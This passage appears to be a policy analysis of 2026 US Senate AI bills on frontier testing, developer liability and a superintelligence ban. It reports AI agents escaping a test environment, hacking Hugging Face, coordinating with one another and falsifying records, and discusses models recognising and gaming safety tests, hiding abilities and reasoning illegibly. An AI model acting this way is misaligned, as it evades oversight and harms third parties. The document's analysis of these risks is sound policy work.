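The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Cruz, was later negotiating a bill of his own. In mid-September 2026, almost a year after introducing their bill, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer," they wrote, as Solender reported. If Congress had enacted the bill when they introduced it, the department's first plan for permanent oversight would have been due the same month as their letter.

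The senators did not get their vote. People who spoke to Gold that month thought only the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill had a chance before 2027, and the Senate left for the pre-election recess without advancing that bill either. On September 30, Blumenthal again urged his colleagues to support the testing bill.

### What happens if a model fails

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a company that took part in the testing program could release a model even if it did badly in the tests. The department would give the company a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but the company could ignore the report. Thune's "light touch" draft would be tougher on this point, because it would let the government block a model it considered unsafe.

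Two other proposals followed in the fall. Maria Cantwell published a six-part framework on October 7. As MeriTalk describes it, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test systems continuously, and independent auditors would verify that developers met the standards before release. Developers would also have to report incidents, including any loss of control over autonomous agents. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not require such reports, so the Energy Department might not know what to ask developers for.

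Mark Warner, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, all Democrats, sponsored the second proposal, which *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before releasing them, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). The sponsors tried to force a floor vote around the end of September, but a Republican objected. Schatz told Grube that agents were already escaping and causing real harm, and that the companies should not be regulating themselves. He said he didn't know whether AI would try to kill people, but he wanted to reduce the possibility.

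| | Hawley-Blumenthal | Cantwell | Warner-Schatz-Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The Energy Department, with independent assessors where feasible | Government and independent experts; independent auditors | Government receives the model; press accounts name no tester |
| When | On no fixed schedule; taking part is a condition of release | Continuously, with an audit before release | Before release |
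| After a failed test | A report to the developer, but no bar on release | No consequence reported | No consequence reported |
| Penalty for refusing | At least $1 million a day | None reported | None reported |

An earlier Warner bill was more specific about the penalty for refusal. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day. The later bill may have different terms.

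Senators agree more easily on a test than on what should happen when a model fails it. If failing automatically blocks a release, the testers' mistakes could cost a company a lot of money, and the company will fight over every question. If failing has no consequence, the government may know that a model is dangerous and be unable to stop its release. Cantwell's plan for an audit before release implies that a company would have to pass, but the published outline leaves open who would stop a company that failed.

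### A model that knows it is taking a test

Hawley chairs the Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which held a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30. Several witnesses, including some who wanted more testing, cast doubt on tests.

Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told senators that models increasingly detect when someone is evaluating them, and that their behavior in a test "will soon provide almost no evidence" of how they will behave in a new situation (Kokotajlo, 2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests.

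A safety test reveals much less if models can recognize it. Suppose that one advanced model in ten would turn against its instructions in some important situation, and that safe models always pass the test. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous models, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If models have learned to recognize the test and it catches only 10% of the dangerous ones, that chance is about 9%, barely lower than the 10% before testing. The government would have learned almost nothing despite a great deal of work, and the company could advertise that its model had passed.

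Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI, accepted much of this but proposed changing where the testing happens. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that under "embedded evaluations," independent researchers would have the same access as a company's employees throughout a model's development. They could watch the model do ordinary work, where it would have more trouble recognizing a test than it would when answering a set of questions in a government laboratory. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the government a company's materials on request, but it does not explicitly provide for placing researchers inside the company.

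Hobbhahn also wanted developers to preserve their models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. Investigators can check this reasoning for signs of deception. But when Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI was from communicating in a form people couldn't interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English the year before. Hobbhahn said nobody had a reliable technical solution. A law requiring readable reasoning might keep companies from making the problem worse, but it would forbid some methods that make models more capable.

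Tests are still worth having, because the government can learn a great deal from a failed test even when it learns little from a pass. If a model breaks out of a sealed computer during an evaluation, officials know it can. Testers can also measure whether a model can hack or copy itself more easily than whether it would, and officials could require stronger isolation based on ability alone. A model might hide its abilities too, but a tester with its weights can retrain it to try harder, which an outsider who can only send it questions can't do.

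Kokotajlo's own proposals depended less on testing. He asked for much more disclosure. He complained that METR, the evaluation group that studied the Hugging Face attack, could investigate only one of several incidents and had just six days on site. He also wanted the companies to spend less of their computing power on automating AI research. By the estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. An auditor could check such a limit without trusting a model's answers, but would need a workable way to distinguish AI research from other uses of computing power.

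His forecast also makes the Hawley-Blumenthal timetable look slow. He gave about a 50% chance that companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028. If Congress passed the testing bill early in 2027, the department would deliver its plan early in 2028, and Congress would then have to write and pass a second law.

### "Don't blame us"

Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September, relying mainly on METR's findings about the Hugging Face breach. He invited Sam Altman to the September 30 hearing, but Altman declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

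Hawley said at the hearing that he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He objected to companies that said their products were out of control and then denied responsibility for them. MeriTalk quoted him as saying he was tired of "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us." He also rejected the companies' requests for an exemption from antitrust law and proposed instead that "if you break it, you pay for it."

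This argument can persuade people who think the talk of extinction is nonsense. A carmaker that announced that its cars sometimes drove off by themselves would expect recalls and lawsuits. Hawley's examples were an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, and a senator can want someone held liable for such harm without having a theory of superintelligence.

A liability law could also make the companies quieter. If a chief executive's warning can help a plaintiff show that the company knew about a danger, its lawyers will advise him to stop giving warnings. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records and find more break-ins. A liability law would work better alongside a duty to report incidents, so that a company couldn't protect itself by keeping silent. Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents may never become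 public.

### What Hawley and Murphy would change

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already covers some of this, and victims can sue under it. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) argues that the act's recklessness provision could apply to a company that deliberately disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to an outside network. But the provision applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and then recklessly causes damage. No person at OpenAI is known to have intended the entry into Hugging Face, so a court would have to decide whether a machine's intentions count.

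Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that this need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws. He said state negligence and product liability laws, along with federal rules against unfair business practices, might fill some of the gap, but he expected years of confusing cases. One such case began on September 29, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law, asking for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

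Hawley and Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out the terms:

- The hacking law would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
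- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offenses.

Hawley described the plan as a penalty for recklessness, which in law usually means ignoring a known risk. "Had reason to know" is a lower standard, closer to ordinary carelessness, and is common in civil suits but severe in a criminal law. Murphy said executives could face prison. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that legal experts at an October event warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

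A clear benefit of the lower standard is that companies would have less reason to avoid testing their agents for hacking skills. If only actual knowledge counted, a company might skip the tests so that it could later plead ignorance, but under the bill that would be a poor defense. If Congress also passed the testing bill, a federal report that an agent could hack would weaken the defense further, provided that prosecutors could use a classified report in court. A failed test would then have a consequence, which the testing bill itself does not provide.

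OpenAI could hardly have claimed ignorance over Hugging Face, because it was testing how well its models could hack. The dispute would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable, given that its staff had noticed models reaching the internet weeks earlier. The law would have applied even though OpenAI had never released the main model involved, because it would cover the damage the model did to someone else.

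RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the plan to making carmakers pay when robbers use their product as a getaway car. The comparison is fair when a criminal directs an agent. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told the subcommittee about an attacker who used AI to try thousands of passwords at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed only because the utility had changed its default passwords. The attacker deserves most of the blame in that case. But no criminal was directing the agent at Hugging Face, and if nobody can sue the developer in a case like that, the victim has to bear the cost.

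Developers also have other ways to pass on that cost. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can decide whether the provider or its customer pays, but it can't normally take away the rights of a hospital that never signed it, or transfer a criminal charge.

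RedState also warned that heavy liability would discourage American development while China continued its own, and Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing mostly shared his critics' concern about China. How much the bill would discourage development would depend on how courts read "reasonable safeguards." A company with good isolation and monitoring would have a defense under the bill. Ohm wanted to go further and impose strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would then pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

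### Harms too large to pay for

Hawley predicted that companies would take more care over how they trained their agents if they knew they would be liable. That is plausible when the harm is an emergency room's systems crashing, but a company can't pay more than it has. If *p* is the probability of a disaster, *D* the damage and *A* everything the company owns, its expected loss is at most *p* times the smaller of *D* and *A*.

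Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion. The expected damage is $2 billion, so a $500 million precaution that prevents the disaster is worth buying. But the company can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and it will skip the precaution if it considers only money. If the disaster were human extinction, no one would be left to sue.

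Supporters of liability reply, among other things, that small accidents and catastrophes can have the same causes, so a company that pays for small break-ins may fix the poor isolation or slow response that would have allowed a large one. This is their best reply for the risks Hawley talks about, though Kokotajlo warned that companies tend to apply "duct tape" and mistake it for a solution. A model that has learned to conceal its misbehavior might also cause few small accidents before a very large one.

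The Hawley-Murphy bill relies on prison and court orders as well as money. An executive may fear prison even if the company could never pay for the damage, and attorneys general could ask a court to stop an attempted hack before it did any harm. They would have to find out about the attempt in time, which is another reason to require incident reports.

The panel that Keith covered also discussed a proposal for compulsory insurance based on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. The act requires nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents through an industry fund, and it caps their total liability. AI insurers would have an incentive to inspect developers' precautions and charge more for bad ones. But they would struggle to set prices because no AI catastrophe has happened, and the public would still bear any losses above the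 cap. For losses that large, rules that apply before the damage have a clear advantage over liability afterwards.

### Blackburn's other bills

Marsha Blackburn used the same warnings to press for a much wider set of laws. Her September op-ed opened with Jacob Coxon's resignation and the July break-ins. She then moved from rogue agents to people who misuse AI for weapons, sexual abuse images of children, chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, and developers that train models on artists' work without paying. She also blamed data centers for higher utility bills.

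She asked for floor votes on two bills that had cleared their committees. The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to be safe for children by default, and the NO FAKES Act would make it illegal to create a digital copy of someone's voice or likeness without permission. She also promoted her own draft for a single national AI rulebook, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She had taken up these causes before. She represents Tennessee, where many musicians live, and she asked Altman about songwriters' royalties when he first testified in 2023.

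Blackburn argued that light-touch internet rules, including a privacy standard, would have given Congress a foundation for dealing with many of today's AI threats. That is plausible for deepfakes and the misuse of personal data, but it is hard to see how a privacy law would have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment. The harms to children and artists are better documented than any forecast of extinction and are reason enough to legislate, but the Senate could pass both of her bills without reducing the danger that Coxon described.

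## The proposal to ban superintelligence

Josh Hawley proposes testing and liability as companies keep building more powerful AI, while Bernie Sanders wants them to stop before they reach superintelligence. On September 23, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

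### If they can't control it, they shouldn't build it

Sanders bases his case on statements by people who build AI and on incidents involving AI systems. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* reports that he quoted the July letter from AI company employees and Dario Amodei's description of AI systems as "unpredictable and difficult to control." His office's September 3 announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another before the Hugging Face break-in, including "We should obey collective."

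The announcement also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay their work if it advanced faster than their safeguards. Sanders said none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused its model training after the break-in, but the company released a new model, Astra, the day Sanders spoke.

His argument is strongest when applied to systems that don't exist yet. Evan Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. If people lost control of such a system, they might never regain it, so nobody could learn from the first failure. Models increasingly recognize safety tests, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster. Not building the system is the only precaution that doesn't depend on an unproven method. A senator can accept all this without thinking catastrophe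 is likely. According to AP, Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Regulators would not let a drug company sell a product if the company gave those odds for it.

Sanders weakens the argument when he says companies are already losing control. OpenAI was still able to stop its agents in July, and Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. The break-ins are better evidence of developers making serious mistakes, even with weaker systems, than of lost control.

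The argument that nobody can control superintelligence also doesn't fully support a permanent ban, because it would no longer apply if somebody learned how. The 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition allowed for this, but the bill doesn't. Casar gives another reason for a ban when he warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans." A perfectly obedient system could give its owner enormous power over everyone else, and better safety research wouldn't solve that. Congress could repeal the ban later, though repeal would also have to get past a filibuster.

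### The ban, the pause and the department

The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). It would also ban systems with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

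The pause would cover far more than superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally applies the pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems (fine-tuning is further training on selected examples), or deploy any they had not already released.

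Developers use fine-tuning to correct unsafe behavior, and safety researchers use it to study how that behavior arises. Unless the final law exempted this work, a company that found a dangerous fault in a model during the pause might have to withdraw the model rather than fix it.

The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Press accounts give no deadline. Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm its secretary, and companies might challenge its rules in court. A president could prolong the pause by leaving jobs unfilled, and even one who opposed it would have to build up the department to end it.

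After the pause, developers would submit plans to the department before starting work on an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The department, helped by scientific advisers, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and could order a system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled. John Thune's draft would let the government block a finished model, but the department would be involved before training began. Casar defended that degree of control by saying cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

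The penalties are severe:

- Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.
- Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.
- A company could face a "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. It could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

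### Would today's models count?

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published with their first announcement, set a lower threshold for superintelligence than the September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The table compares both with the testing bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

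| | Sanders-Casar, September 3 | Sanders-Casar, September 23 | Hawley-Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Exceeds people "across most domains" | Matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks |
| Danger | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Can destroy or disempower humanity | Could change its own functions and so escape human control |
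| What qualifies | Either one | Either one | Both, plus long autonomous work |
| Systems easily modified to qualify | Covered, for ability | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Consequence | Prohibition | Prohibition | Government assessment |

Models already on sale probably met the September 3 ability test. Their predecessors were passing professional exams in 2025, and law, medicine, science and programming are a broad range of domains in the ordinary sense. The frontier models of late 2026 also solve complex, multistep problems on their own. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under the September 3 wording, the government could have had to supervise the destruction of products millions of people were using.

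The later wording is harder to meet because a model has to exceed people, not just match them, and do so in most domains. But the published summary doesn't say which people. Suppose officials listed 100 fields, and a model beat a typical adult in 80 of them but the average specialist in only 30. The model would be an illegal superintelligence if "human" means a typical adult, but well below the threshold if it means a specialist. Today's best models might already meet the typical-adult standard, since few adults could pass a medical licensing exam, though officials would also have to decide how to count simple tasks that the models still get wrong.

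A statute would also have to make clear whether a thousand cooperating copies are one system. In the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand agents together did what none could do alone, and no single agent had to be superhuman.

The danger test is much further from being met. Amodei forecasts that rogue agents could take over the internet, but even that would fall short of disempowering humanity. The danger test is also closer to what Sanders fears, because it would cover a system with a few catastrophic skills and exclude one that was merely good at most things. But nobody can safely check by experiment whether a model could overthrow the government, so officials would have to infer it from smaller abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

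The ban on precursors covers some of those smaller abilities, so it may affect existing models more than the ban on superintelligence would. The records that OpenAI's agents falsified in July suggest a capacity to deceive, and the biological-weapons safeguards that developers added in 2025 suggest that some models might fail that test too. Tom's Guide notes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but its reach depends largely on how strong a precursor must be to count. If any capacity to deceive were enough, the bill would ban a model for being able to write a convincing liar into a novel, which would be absurd.

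Hawley and Blumenthal's definition can be looser because the government would study a system that met it. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, someone who misjudged whether a system met the definition could go to prison.

### Sanders looks for allies

Sanders held a private briefing for senators on September 16, a week before he unveiled the bill. Axios reported beforehand that it would be bipartisan and would cover AI's "extraordinary dangers." Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, as experts due to take part. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) confirms that Sanders hosted colleagues for a briefing with experts that week. Journalists did not report which senators came or how many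 were Republicans, so the briefing isn't evidence of support in either party.

The day before, Sanders had appeared at a Washington conference with Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. Both attacked the AI industry's leaders, but WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported that they agreed on little about what to do. Sanders hoped Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who said "We're not doomers," wanted to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

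Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original House sponsors, wants her party to put the ban and the pause at the top of its agenda. Press accounts name no senator besides Sanders as a sponsor. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and was still there in November.

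Some AI company employees supported the bill, going further than most of Congress. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong." Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. Their support weakens the claim that only outsiders want a ban, though the July employees' letter had asked for much less.

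In the first week of December, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be considered a national emergency. He called it "insane" to keep building a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people say they can't control, AP reported. A formal declaration would normally have to come from the president, and Trump had told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in."

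### Enforcement, other countries and lost benefits

Officials can enforce a ban only if they can find the people breaking it. Companies would struggle to hide large training runs, which need big data centers and a lot of electricity. But a dangerous system might one day need fewer operations than the threshold of 10²⁵. The secretary could adjust the threshold every year, which is more flexible than the Hawley-Blumenthal rule that Congress must approve any change, but lowering it would bring more ordinary AI work under the department's control. The nuclear comparison is weakest here, because the chips that train AI have many other uses and weapons-grade uranium has few.

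The penalties could also undermine the monitoring. A company that suspected it had built a banned system would have a strong reason not to tell the government if doing so might lead to the company's dissolution. The recklessness standard gives some protection to careful developers who unexpectedly build such a system, and a promise of leniency for prompt disclosure would protect them further.

The ban would not stop developers in other countries, and Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to use export controls and seek such agreements, but the American pause would take effect without them. Sanders responds by citing the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty is a good precedent for talks between rivals, but it bound both countries, and Reagan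 didn't give up American missiles first.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), objected that the country would lose medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. He called "banning advances in artificial intelligence" a profound mistake in the statement from ITIF (2026). Casar replied on the day of the unveiling that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs.

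Casar is right that people could keep using many existing tools and that researchers could build smaller ones. But Castro was responding to the September 3 definition, which probably covered leading models, so he was exaggerating less than it might seem. The bill's two-year pause might delay a cure by up to two years, while its permanent ban would rule out any cure that only a superintelligent system could find. Supporters have to believe either that weaker AI will find most of those cures or that the danger is great enough to justify losing them.

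### Does the ban make other bills look moderate?

A far-reaching proposal can help a milder one by making it look like a compromise, but no senator is known to have backed a narrower bill because of the proposed ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach," Roll Call reported. His response is consistent with that effect, but he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi on September 2, the day before Sanders announced the ban, so the ban didn't cause him to take a more moderate position.

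The ban could also hurt milder bills by letting opponents treat every rule as a halt to AI development. House Speaker Mike Johnson did something like this in a mid-September CNN interview. He rejected a moratorium and said the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed "to try to regulate AI," WYSO reported. Trump added to the confusion by ordering the government to call all AI "super intelligence," which makes a ban on superintelligence sound as if it would cover chatbots too.

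Johnson's remark is more direct evidence than Steinhauser's, but it doesn't show that Sanders caused the problem. Amodei had called for a slower pace that same weekend, and three rival leaders had backed him, so Johnson could have been responding to them. The narrower bills also faced other obstacles. Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's kill switch bill because he thought it was too broad, and Ted Cruz blamed the stalled talks on a lack of agreement between the parties. Neither is reported to have mentioned Sanders's ban.

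## Can warnings from AI companies be trusted?

Bernie Sanders built his case for a ban largely on what AI developers say about their own technology. Similar statements made Vice President JD Vance suspicious. He found it odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, which he said came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse," according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

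### Sacks and the fixed costs

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has made this charge in the most detail. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as quoted in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. In May 2025, Sacks had called a superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry, but said people were hyping it far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

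His economic argument is that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose audits and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend half. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), when Dario Amodei outlined new legislation on November 30, Sacks replied that big laboratories could absorb such costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

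Large companies have profited from regulation before. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026) gives the example of Chicago's big meatpackers, who had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 they persuaded Congress to keep paying for the inspectors and to extend the requirements to smaller competitors. But the law was also a landmark in food safety, so the packers' motives don't show that the public would have been better off without it.

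A size threshold removes much of the burden on startups. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The startup in the example would owe nothing. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that Meta is the most exposed competitor, because it lets people download its models. But the article puts Meta's profit last year at over $60 billion, so audit fees would hardly matter. A requirement to get approval before release could hurt Meta more, because it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

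Sacks also asked why Anthropic and OpenAI needed anyone's permission to slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him writing in September that they set the frontier, so they should "go ahead." Both companies have slowed down a little. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei responds that regulation also covers companies that won't cooperate. One company can manage a six-week delay, but if it waited a year, it could lose its lead to a rival that takes fewer precautions.

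### "No, no, no"

Critics on the left distrust the companies just as much but want more regulation. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said the executives' warnings deserved attention but that letting them design their own safeguards would be a grave mistake, Common Dreams reported. At the September 30 hearing, Josh Hawley said "no, no, no" to the companies' proposals, objecting to their writing the regulations and to an antitrust exemption that would let them work together, according to MeriTalk.

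Sacks's charge is a reason to reject the rules that companies propose, whereas Greer's is a reason to write stricter rules without the companies. A senator who says only that the companies are self-interested hasn't given a reason to vote either way.

### What a warning is worth

A warning is evidence of danger only if the company is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose a senator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular danger is real. If warnings attract investors, a company might give one 80% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't. A warning should then raise the senator's estimate only to about 13%. If warnings are expensive, the company might give one 40% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. A warning should then raise the estimate to about 47%.

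A warning against the speaker's own interest can be strong evidence, but it isn't clear that the forecasts of catastrophe were against the companies' interest. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the companies sold shares to the public, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

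Admitting specific failures seems riskier for a company than making predictions. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents, and eight states suing OpenAI want a court to stop it from testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent about the attack, because Hugging Face had already reported it. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records and could more easily have kept quiet. Its disclosure therefore deserves more weight than either company's predictions.

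If Sacks is right about the companies' motives, senators should discount the warning and return to their earlier view of the danger, rather than take the warning as evidence that the danger is small. For the same reason, they should discount reassurance from people with money at stake. For example, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for training AI, told Trump that there had been too much alarmism.

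Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it." Their sincerity is plausible, but sincere people can be wrong, and a company known for worrying about AI will tend to recruit people who already worry about it.

Researchers who resign have less to gain. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up unvested equity. But Townhall reports that he received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. It also reports that the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people running groups with funding linked to another investor. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI forecaster, said he had counseled Coxon before the resignation.

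This affects how senators should weigh agreement among witnesses, though it doesn't show that anyone paid Coxon to say something he didn't believe. If five researchers share friends, funders and reading, their warnings may come from one line of reasoning and are weaker evidence than the same warning from five strangers.

### The antitrust request

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, which could include a pact to develop products more slowly. Amodei wrote in September that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions. OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some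 senators tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill.

Sacks called the idea a cartel, and Hawley refused to let the companies collude "any further." Their objection is much stronger against an agreement on how quickly everyone may improve than against sharing safety information. The leading companies could use such an agreement to protect their lead. But if OpenAI tells Google how its agents escaped from a test, Google can fix a similar weakness, and customers lose nothing.

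Congress could write an antitrust exemption that covers security information but not release dates, prices or the pace of development. It could also set the pace of development by law. Each company would then follow the law without agreeing on anything with its rivals, which would remove most of the need for an exemption.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on October 16, let people compare the company's warnings with the law it wanted. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have a model suspended only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Reuters reported that the draft barred every other federal agency and official from suspending a model.

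Those conditions were stricter than they sounded. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, pointed out that the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The court would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does.

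Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favorable. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from the summer. He was surprised that the outside evaluators wouldn't need a government license. The laboratories would choose and pay the evaluators, who could compete for business by being cheap and undemanding. The draft did forbid tying their pay to the result, but evaluators who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to please the laboratories.

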